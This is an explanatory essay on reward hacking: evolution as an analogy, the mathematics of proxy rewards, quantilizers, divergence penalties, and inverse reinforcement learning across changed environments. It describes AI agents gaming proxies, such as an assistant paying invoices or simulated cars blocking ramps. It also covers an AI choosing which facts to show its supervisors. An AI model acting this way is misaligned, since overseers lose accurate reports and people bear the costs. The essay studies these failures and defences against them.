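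People in 2025 still avoid pain and like sugar, as their ancestors did. They also drink Coca-Cola, explore imaginary landscapes while sitting indoors, and take Ozempic because they don't like the appetite they evolved to have. Byrnes notes that many inventions satisfy evolved drives more directly than anything in the ancestral environment did, and he thinks cultures tend to drift towards reward hacking. The drift has limits. Commenters on his post pointed out that smoking spread and then declined as societies turned against it, and that people still try hard to avoid injury even though the danger now comes from cars.

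Ev's other creatures have surprised her too, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived. Humans have surprised her mostly through changes they made themselves, which Byrnes calls self-generated distribution shifts. People come up with ideas, keep the ones that hold up and build on them. This works in any field, because bad ideas about physics or farming eventually fail. It also keeps producing new options, and people can't test by experiment whether their drives still lead where Ev wanted.

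Byrnes thinks the disagreement between Soares and Millidge depends heavily on supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years. If people instead review each discovery as it comes, they can give feedback on the options it opens up, and Millidge is right that they can judge things they could never have invented. The office manager would hear that the assistant can now pay invoices and could tell it not to. If an AI makes discoveries on its own for months, it has to rank the new options using whatever motives it already has.

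Byrnes expects that AIs will eventually work alone, because an AI that runs a company has to keep working out things that nobody predicted. He isn't sure whether good motives would survive this, but leans towards pessimism. He also doubts that supervision will mean much once the AI understands far more than its supervisor, because the AI will then have to choose which facts to mention and how to present them.

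Readers gave two reasons to think developers can do better than Ev. The first is that language models learn from millions of personal stories, court decisions and works of philosophy, which give far more detail about human values than a taste for sugar gives about reproduction. The second is that goals that refer to concepts should carry over to new situations better than drives that respond to simple sensations. Byrnes agrees that developers may be able to choose an AI's goals more directly, but he notes that this has no historical precedent. For the same reason, human evolution provides only limited evidence against this approach.

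### Do AIs now make discoveries on their own?

In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models did not yet build on their own ideas to any significant degree. They could tell good ideas from bad ones, but whatever they worked out was lost after the conversation unless developers trained the models on it. He added that this could change quickly.

Byrnes already made an exception for mathematics. Systems such as AlphaProof search for proofs and test them with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs with certainty. In theory, they can keep improving this way without new human data. No such program can check whether a business plan or a moral argument is right.

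Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026) set a harder test, which was to start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He considered the models of the time comically far from passing. On the separate problem of lasting learning, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution during 2026. Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026) argued that models can't acquire this ability by imitating people, but left open whether developers could supply it with a separate training process.

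Experiments on whether good behavior carries over to new situations have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that training a model on documents about aligned behavior had an effect in situations close to those documents, but a smaller one in more realistic chats and agent tasks. Rewarding a model directly for good behavior in health conversations worked better, and also reduced deception and reward hacking on other subjects.

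### The drug that nobody tried

Evolved drives are a reward function, and people learn their adult values from it. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd proposes that these values are largely the outputs of a critic in the brain. If a light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's brain comes to release dopamine when the light appears. If food follows only half the time, it releases roughly half as much. Herd suggests that a person who values freedom has learned to respond to the idea of freedom in the same way. He acknowledges that nobody has direct data on such abstract cases, since most of the good evidence comes from animals in simple tasks.

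The brain's scores also depend on recent experience. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four, but a response only about 40% as large in an animal that has recently had ten. A new option can therefore make an old one seem less attractive, which never happens with a fixed reward model.

People don't always want what would most excite their reward system, so studying only the reward circuitry can give a wrong picture of their values. A commenter on Herd's post pointed out that they don't want heroin, even though it would excite their reward system a great deal. Their explanation was that the actor learned its habits over a life without heroin, and those habits happen to lead away from the drug.

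Herd replied that the critic still plays a part. When he considers heroin, he thinks of the characters in *Trainspotting*, who steal to pay for the next dose, and his critic gives that future a terrible score. But he agreed that the actor controls a lot of behavior, and that someone who never thought about the consequences might act on the prediction that heroin will feel wonderful.

Both explanations allow for an option that a person never chooses, even though their reward system would score it extremely highly. This supports Turner's view that a capable agent doesn't have to seek out high scores. An assistant might likewise keep asking its manager about invoices after it gets the bank account, because it always has, even if its critic would score paying them higher. Experiments on small agents, described later, measure this kind of disagreement between actor and critic.

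Habit protects people less well once they have tried the drug. The commenter accepted that a person who became addicted would come to value heroin, because the reward would retrain the actor. An assistant that keeps learning after it gets new tools runs the same risk the first time it pays a bill and someone thanks it. Herd's explanation also requires that the person can predict what addiction is like. People can do that mainly because others took heroin before them, but the first agent to get a new option has no one to learn from.

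### One species and no control group

Human history shows that drives can serve a goal for a very long time and then serve it much less well after the creatures that have them invent new options. A single example can't show how often this happens. Cannell notes that no one has found the ruins of dinosaur cities, which is some evidence that intelligent species don't usually die out this way. But he acknowledges that if they usually did, people would probably not be here to look for the ruins.

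It is just as hard to say what caused the change. Language, farming, wealth and contraception had overlapping effects, and no second group of humans received the same inventions with different drives. The closest comparison is between societies. Many rich countries have too few births to keep their populations stable, while the Amish have large families, and nobody supposes that the Amish have different innate drives. Culture evidently has a large effect on birth rates, which makes it harder to infer anything about reward functions from them.

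Researchers can use artificial agents to make the comparison that is missing from human evolution. They can train a hundred copies of the same agent, give fifty of them a new action, and count how many in each group still do what their trainers wanted.

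## Mathematical results on choosing from a larger set of options

Researchers can answer part of the question mathematically, without training an agent. They define a true reward and a proxy, list the options, and work out what an agent that follows the proxy would do as the list grows. The simplest results keep each option's proxy score and true value fixed and change only the list. Changes in how the environment responds to an action need separate mathematics.

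### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such switch exists, the two are *unhackable*, even if one reward scores two policies equally and the other doesn't. The definition depends on which policies are available, so the same proxy can be unhackable for a limited agent and hackable for one with more options.

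In their example, a household robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms. At first the robot can follow only the first three plans below.

| Plan | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |
| New: clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

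The proxy does not distinguish one clean room from three, but it does not reverse any ranking among the first three plans. Adding the fourth plan leads to a reversal, because the proxy ranks it below cleaning the attic and the owner ranks it above.

This reversal does little harm. The robot underrates the new plan and ignores it, so its top choice is the same as before. The invoice example was worse because the reward model overrated the new option. Skalse and colleagues' definition counts both kinds of reversal, and they grant that it is arguably too strict for this reason. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give no reward for one.

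A proxy that gives 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, is unhackable for every combination of the three rooms. Roughly, for a proxy to be unhackable, the things it omits must not matter more in total than any single thing it includes. Adding a room can break this condition. If the owner adds a cellar worth 1 that the proxy also omits, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the kitchen and cellar has a true value of 2 and a proxy reward of 0, while cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both.

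Allowing random choices also enlarges the set of options. Suppose the robot has only its three original plans but can toss a weighted coin, so that it cleans every room with probability 2/3 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected proxy reward is 0.67 and its expected true reward is 2. Cleaning the attic for certain gives 1 on both, so the two rewards now rank these two options in opposite order.

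Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. This can be shown by finding, for each reward, the mixture of the best and worst policies that is worth exactly as much as some third policy. If the third policy is cleaning the attic, the best policy's weight in that mixture is 100% under the proxy and 33% under the true reward. Any mixture with a weight between those two beats cleaning the attic on the true reward but loses to it on the proxy. The two rewards avoid such conflicts only if they give the same weight for every policy, which means that they rank all policies identically. The result still holds when the comparison is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness.

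If a finite set of policies includes at least two that behave differently, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. One way to find it is to gradually turn the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that rates some policies as equal when the true reward doesn't, but never reverses their order. This proxy is tailored to the original set, so adding a policy later may make it hackable.

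Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so the stronger result applies to them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. They also warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not whether an agent will find it or how much would be lost.

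### Picking the best of a thousand

Estimating the loss requires an assumption about the size of the scoring errors. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent takes the option with the highest score.

With 10 options, the winner's score is about 2.18 on average. Because true values and errors are equally spread out, on average half of that score is true value and half is error, or about 1.09 each. Each half rises to 2.29 with 1,000 options and 3.44 with a million. As options are added, the score overstates the true value of the agent's pick by more, but that true value also grows. This is the arithmetic behind Garrabrant's bell-curve case.

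A less accurate score slows the improvement that comes from adding options, but doesn't reverse it. If the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, only a tenth of a high score reflects true value. The highest-scoring option is then worth 1.03 with 1,000 options and 1.54 with a million.

People often cite *Goodhart's law* in this context, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Garrabrant and David Manheim divided it into four mechanisms in 2018. In *regressional Goodhart*, the one just described, choosing a high score also means choosing an error that happened to raise the score. In *extremal Goodhart*, very high scores occur in circumstances unlike those where people checked the measure, so the old relationship between score and value no longer holds. The AI that ends up building microscopic smiley faces is an extremal case.

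So more options alone need not hurt, but the calculation assumes that the new options resemble the old ones. That is reasonable when an assistant compares a thousand draft emails instead of ten, but not when it gains access to a bank account. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 familiar options, scored with the original errors, and a new tool adds 1,000 more that are just as good on average. The reward model was not trained on anything like the new options, so its errors in scoring them are three times as large. The highest-scoring option will now almost always be a new one, because the larger errors produce the most extreme scores, and its expected true value falls from 2.29 to about 1.03.

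An agent that knew how much to trust each score could avoid this. It would halve the scores of the familiar options, divide those of the new ones by ten, and then do at least as well as before. An ordinary reward model's score doesn't include this information.

### When a few errors are enormous

Many quantities, including financial returns, produce extreme values much more often than a bell curve, which almost never does. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, or formally, if e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Otherwise its tail is *light*.

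Whether a very high score reflects a high true value or a large error depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose an option scores 10, which is the sum of its true value and an error. If values and errors both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a value of 5 and an error of 5 are about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 10. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a value of 0 and an error of 10 are about 20,000 times as likely as the even split.

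The table repeats the earlier calculation with both kinds of error.

| Number of options | Winner's score, bell-curve errors | True value | Winner's score, heavy-tailed errors | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.44 | 140 | 0.03 |

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a longer list of options makes the agent's choice worse. An agent with a million options picks the one with the largest error, which is almost no evidence of that option's quality.

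Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They consider the options that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all options, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent with a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the passing options grows without bound.

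"Catastrophic" here means that the search did no better than picking an option at random, not that it caused a disaster. The harm depends on how bad the average option is, since a random draft email is only useless but a random bank transfer would be a serious problem.

Light tails alone are also not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true values follow a bell curve and the score is exact except for mediocre options, those with true values between −1 and 1, whose errors average zero. A search for very high scores still ends up among the mediocre options, because very high scores come more often from large positive errors than from high true values. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, but it works out to 1, the top of the mediocre range. With either limit, searching more options will not reliably find an excellent one.

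### Leaving out something people value

Errors can be systematic. The cleaning robot's proxy left out the kitchen entirely, and Russell observed that an optimizer tends to push whatever its score doesn't measure to an extreme. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this makes people worse off.

In their model, people value several features of the world and always want more of each. The proxy covers only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so an agent can eventually increase one only by reducing another.

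They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of these four features. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total rises to 20, when all four features stand at 5, so up to that point the proxy appears to work. The total then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement have each reached 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at zero.

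Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. In the example the floor is zero, so people lose about two points compared with the start. For the true value to fall below any level one cares to name, two conditions must hold:

- An omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.
- There must be no way to push any feature towards plus or minus infinity while the true value stays above some fixed level. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least u must be compact for every u.

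A small example illustrates the second condition. Suppose an office values speed s and care c in handling payments, the true value is s + c, and the proxy measures only speed. Let the resource limit be e^s + e^c ≤ 2. At s = 0 and c = 0, the true value is 0. Raising speed to 0.60 forces care down to −1.73 and the total to −1.13. Raising it to 0.69 forces care down to −5.07 and the total to −4.38. Speed can never exceed 0.693, but the agent keeps giving up more care for smaller gains in speed, so the total falls without bound.

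If the limit is instead s + c ≤ 0, giving up one unit of care allows exactly one more unit of speed, so the total can stay at 0 no matter how much care the agent trades for speed. The proxy leaves out as much as before, but optimizing it no longer lowers the true value.

New tools mostly affect the first condition. An assistant that can only write emails can do limited damage to an office's finances, even if its proxy ignores security. With access to the bank account, it could do much more damage.

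NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but two reviewers questioned its model in the published reviews. One wrote that the assumption that more of every feature is always better was "doing a lot of work", and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. Another objected that the model assumes an agent with general abilities, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test the objective until the system performs acceptably. The second objection is somewhat weaker now that a single agent can browse the web, write code and make purchases. The first still holds, because people don't want unlimited amounts of everything, and few of the things they value can decrease without limit.

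Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. People can keep revising the proxy as the world changes, or the agent can hold the features it omits constant. A reviewer pointed out that an agent told to keep a growing tree at a constant height would have to keep cutting it. The reviewer also noted that revising the proxy as they describe requires knowing which features matter most at each moment, which people often don't know.

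### Choosing at random from near the top

Much of the trouble comes from choosing the single highest-scoring option. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that doesn't always do this, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as the replies a careful human assistant might send. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the best-scoring 1%.

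No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If q is 1%, the limit is 100 times, so if the human assistant would pay a fraudster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000. The same limit applies to the expected amount of any kind of harm. It holds however bad the scoring errors are, even if an enemy chose them.

A quantilizer gives up some quality in return. With bell-curve errors, the top 1% of actions have an average true value of 1.88, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000 and 3.44 for the best of a million. With the heavy-tailed errors above, the top 1% average about 0.63, which beats the 0.35 and 0.03 that an agent gets by taking the highest score. The averages for the top 1% don't change if the agent considers more actions from the same base distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*,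 a forum post on Kwa and colleagues' work, likewise notes that capping how much more likely any action can become still gives positive true value when errors have heavy tails.

The protection depends on the base distribution. If the human assistant never had a bank account, the quantilizer will never make a payment, which is safe but defeats the purpose of connecting the account. To make payments possible, the company would have to add them to the base distribution, perhaps by recording how a trusted clerk uses the account. How often the clerk makes serious mistakes would then limit how much protection the quantilizer gives.

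Long tasks weaken the guarantee too. If the agent picks from the top 1% separately at each of three steps, a harmful three-step sequence can become a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over them.

### Staying close to a policy people trust

Developers of language models already use a related safeguard, a penalty for straying from earlier behavior. They usually measure how far the new policy has moved from the old one with *KL divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs.

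Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. If the errors follow the same Student's t distribution as before, a policy could behave normally except that one reply in 100,000 gets a score that is too high by a million or more. Its average score rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.0003. Making these errors rarer and larger can raise the average score without limit and bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no improvement in the replies. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but don't claim that training would usually end at one. They also prove that with light-tailed, independent errors, loosening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit, again assuming that true value has no ceiling.

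*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a guarantee that doesn't require independent errors. It requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that occur under a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

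For example, a designer might use average speed as a proxy for short travel times, since the two are correlated in ordinary traffic. In a simulator, self-driving cars that maximized average speed blocked the ramps onto a highway. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely block ramps, so the designer could not have foreseen this problem from the correlation in ordinary traffic.

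Their main theorem limits how much harm a policy can do if it stays close to the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

The gains are relative to the base policy, in units of its standard deviation. D is the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of distance that grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy does things the base policy rarely does. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If D is 1, the true gain is at least (1/0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If D is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement.

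The formula applies only if the base policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy takes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an assistant's first bank payment, however high the correlation was on emails. It does cover rare actions, but making them much more common raises the proxy gain needed to guarantee improvement. If the base policy makes a certain payment once in 10,000 decisions and the new policy makes it once in 10, D is about 100. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain must then exceed 6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. The KL divergence of the same change is only about 0.6.

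Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations that two policies bring about, not just the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked almost identical action by action, but over time it drove the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps with tools. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties based only on action choices can't guarantee that the true reward won't fall.

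The researchers tested these methods in five settings, and training on the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all of them. In the traffic simulator, true reward (in thousands) fell from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38. With their preferred penalty, it rose to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of a policy trained on the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, penalties on situations and actions together improved on the base policy, but penalties on actions alone did not. For these results, the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method by checking the true reward, which developers usually can't do.

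A guarantee against harm also doesn't ensure improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where a better policy exists within the base policy's range of behavior, but the formula can't show that any policy is an improvement.

### Stopping early or correcting the proxy

Another way to limit the search is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall geometrically, treating each possible policy as a point in a many-sided solid. Training first moves through the interior in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. This also raises the true reward if the directions of fastest increase for the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to continue along that face, and the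 new direction may lower the true reward.

In small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. If developers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can calculate a stopping point that rules out any such fall. Stopping there prevented the fall in every experiment, but the average loss of reward from stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. A new action changes the shape of the solid, so developers would have to recalculate the stopping point. They would also need a new limit on the angle, which is hard to get for an action that nobody has judged.

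Developers can also use the search to find the proxy's mistakes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a flawed proxy, then ask for comparisons between its behavior and that of a trusted reference policy. They use the comparisons to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for behavior it overrated, and repeat the process. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It collects judgments where they are most needed, on the new options that the proxy ranks highest. But the policy has to produce the bad behavior before anyone can correct it, so for a bank account this would have to happen in a simulation.

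### Which assumptions real systems meet

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score extremely highly. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.026, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.35.

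This is mildly reassuring for chatbots but less so for agents, because the tests covered scores for short pieces of text, not for the results of actions. An agent whose reward is trading profit would naturally have a heavy-tailed reward. Developers could cap the reward, but the agent would then have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Real reward models probably don't meet the independence assumption. Experiments on language models have found that true quality falls under heavy optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the text a reward model overrates tends to have features that people dislike. The bell-curve calculation is therefore too optimistic for such models, even when the agent gains no new tools.

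The guarantees for quantilizers and for staying close to a base policy depend less on the proxy's errors and more on having a good record of past behavior. A company can often get such a record for email, since people have written millions of messages. When an agent has just received a tool, the company has no record of the agent using it and doesn't know the correlation between proxy and true reward. It can use human records instead if people have used the same tool for the same purpose, as clerks have with bank accounts, but it can't do this for a strategy that the agent invented.

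## Mathematical results on carrying a learned reward into a changed environment

In the results so far, each option's score and true value stayed fixed as the list of options grew. When the environment responds differently, an old action can lead to a new outcome, so its true value changes too. A critic can then be out of date, and a reward model may have learned a reward that was right only for the old environment.

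### How a new action makes a critic out of date

Suppose an agent can go to situation A, which leads to a reward of 5, or to situation B, which leads to 3. Its critic has learned both values correctly and ranks A first. The agent then gains a new action at B that leads to a reward of 8. The reward function hasn't changed, since it would always have given 8 to that outcome. But B is now worth 8, so the critic is wrong to rank A first.

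This follows from what a critic predicts. For an agent that always chooses well, the value of a situation s is

V(s) = the highest value, over the available actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next situation)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A new tool adds to the available actions, different dynamics change which situation comes next, and an agent that plans further ahead may have a higher γ. A reward model has to learn only r, while a critic combines all of these into one number.

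An agent that follows the old critic will keep going to A and never try the new action at B, so it won't get the experience that would correct the critic. People lose out if the reward of 8 reflects something they want. If the reward model has overrated the outcome, as it did with the invoice payment, the outdated critic happens to protect people until someone retrains it. This protection is unreliable because critics can also overrate unfamiliar actions, as later experiments on small agents show.

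A planner with a good world model can avoid the problem by predicting the result of taking the new action at B and looking up that result's reward. The planner's choice then depends on whether the reward model learned the right reward.

### Different rewards behind the same behavior

Most of the relevant mathematics comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. The expert is a person or agent that already does the task well. Researchers usually assume that the expert takes every action sometimes but better actions more often. With two actions, this gives the same logistic formula that reward models use for comparisons.

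Suppose an expert can either press a button, which lights a green or a red lamp with equal chance, or walk away, which is worth 0. If the expert presses the button 73% of the time, the formula implies that a press is worth 1 on average. The demonstrations don't determine how much each lamp is worth.

| Possible reward | Value of pressing (50% green) | Value of pressing (80% green) | Value if the agent can choose green |
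|---|---|---|---|
| Green 2, red 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Green 1, red 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green 0, red 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

All three rewards perfectly explain the expert's behavior at the original machine. If an upgrade lets the agent choose the lamp, the first reward is higher for green and the last is higher for red. Watching the expert at the original machine for another year would not help to choose between the rewards.

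Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. While the environment stays the same, the ambiguity is harmless, because every reward that fits such an expert's behavior ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate measure disagreement between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they are opposites. If the dynamics change in even one situation, then whatever the expert did, some rewards that fit the old behavior have a disagreement of 1 in the changed environment.

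They illustrate this with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that tries to step right lands directly to its right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal chance. One reward gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse the signs for landings on the left and give 0 for moving straight up or down, so every action on the slippery floor has the same average reward under both. On a dry floor, where every step lands where the agent aims, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

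Recovering the old critic exactly would not solve the problem because, as Skalse and Abate point out, different rewards can also produce the same value function. In the button example, the critic gives pressing a value of 1 under all three rewards, so nobody could infer from it how the reward depends on the lamps.

### Why a tiny change can be enough

The size of the change doesn't matter because rewards in this theorem have no upper or lower limit. Any rewards of the form 1 + d for green and 1 − d for red fit the expert's behavior at the button. If a new machine lights the green lamp 51% of the time, the expected reward for pressing is 1 + 0.02d, which is 21 when d = 1,000 and −19 when d = −1,000.

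If people know that both lamps are worth between −1 and 3, then d must lie between −2 and 2. Pressing the new machine's button is therefore worth between 0.96 and 1.04, so the ambiguity hardly matters. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove more generally that when rewards are bounded, a reward learned from one expert carries over to sufficiently similar dynamics with limited error. They also assume that rewards depend on the situation and the action, but not on the next situation. The lamps pose the same problem under that assumption, as long as each lit lamp counts as a situation with its own reward.

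Skalse and Abate's theorem is a worst-case result, like the one on unhackability. It proves that some badly wrong reward fits the data, but not that training will find it. Skalse and Abate suggest that the learned reward may well be close to the true one if the true reward is probably simple, the learning method is biased toward simple rewards, and the simple rewards that fit the data don't differ much. But a bias toward simplicity can also lead to the wrong reward. In the button example, "both lamps are worth 1" is arguably the simplest explanation, and it is wrong if green is worth 2 and red is worth nothing.

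Planning further ahead causes similar trouble. Suppose an office assistant can make a customer a hasty promise that brings a reward of 5 now and −10 at the next step. For an expert with a discount factor of 0.5, these cancel out, because 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. The expert would behave the same way under a second reward function that gave the promise 0 at both steps. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the promise is worth 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4 under the first reward function but 0 under the second, so the two lead to different behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor can cause such disagreements, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

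### Watching experts in two environments

A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the expert also visits a machine that lights the green lamp on 80% of presses, and the expert presses its button on 83% of visits. By the logistic formula, a press there is worth 1.6. Only "green 2, red 0" gives 1 at the first machine and 1.6 at the second.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition under which two experts are enough. They start from a formula for every reward that fits one expert:

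r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, and λ reflects how randomly the expert acts. The function v can take any value in each situation, so it adds one free number per situation. With |S| situations, two experts leave 2|S| free numbers. Both experts must have the same reward, so setting their two formulas equal gives a system of linear equations. If its matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the data determine the reward except for a constant added everywhere, which doesn't affect any choice. The researchers tested 100 random examples with 18 situations and 5 actions, and the rank was always the required 35.

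If part of an environment, such as the weather or the stock market, develops independently of what the agent does, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. For example, if nobody can make it rain, a preference for rain doesn't affect anyone's choices, so the experts' behavior can't show whether they have it.

This kind of ambiguity often does no harm. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues found that four experts, each facing a different wind pattern, were enough to train an agent that acted optimally under new wind patterns, even though the reward itself stayed ambiguous. They prove that the learned reward carries over to another environment exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. The learned reward would fail this test if the agent gained a tool for controlling the weather, because the best action would then depend on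 how much reward rain brings.

These results assume that researchers know exactly how often the expert takes each action. In practice, they have to estimate this from a limited number of demonstrations, and how many they need depends on how different the two environments are. At the 80% machine, an expert who values green at 2 and red at 0 presses the button 83% of the time, while one with those values swapped presses it 60% of the time. About 15 visits would make that gap twice its standard error. At a 51% machine, the experts press the button 73.5% and 72.7% of the time, and reaching the same threshold would take about 13,000 visits.

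Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where this leads to a serious mistake. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in a good state and 0 for each step in a bad one. In the first environment, it has a 75% chance of landing in the bad state at each step, whatever it does. In the second, the chance is 25%, except that one action in the bad state makes it slightly more likely to stay there. The rank condition holds however small that effect is. But actions hardly matter in either environment, so the two experts look almost optimal even under the negative of the true reward.

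Suppose researchers learn that negative reward and use it in a third environment, where one action keeps the agent in the bad state and the other moves it permanently to the good one. At each step in the bad state, an agent with the true reward has about a 79% chance of leaving, while an agent with the learned reward has only about a 4% chance. Averaged over the two starting states, the total score of the agent with the learned reward is about 4.81 below the best possible score of about 16.2. Both scores include a bonus for acting randomly. The paper's printed formula for the third environment appears to contain a misprint, but the version described here reproduces the 4.81.

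Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle, θ. For each environment, they take the set of changes to the reward that would not affect the expert's behavior there, and θ measures how differently the two sets are oriented. If both experts are optimal under the learned reward to within an error e, then in any new environment

loss ≤ e / (C × sin²(θ/2))

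where C depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the guarantee about four times weaker. C can also be extremely small. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1 on the bonus for randomness, one factor in their bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The formula is useful for showing what helps, but it would rarely certify a real system. In their experiments, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind and in a grid with rearranged controls.

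### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for a learner to request the different environments it needs. The method suits cases where the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is expensive. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

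The learner has a fixed list of environments. It first requests demonstrations in each of them in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates the *information gain* for each environment P:

g(P) = the largest eigenvalue of H⁻¹ H_P

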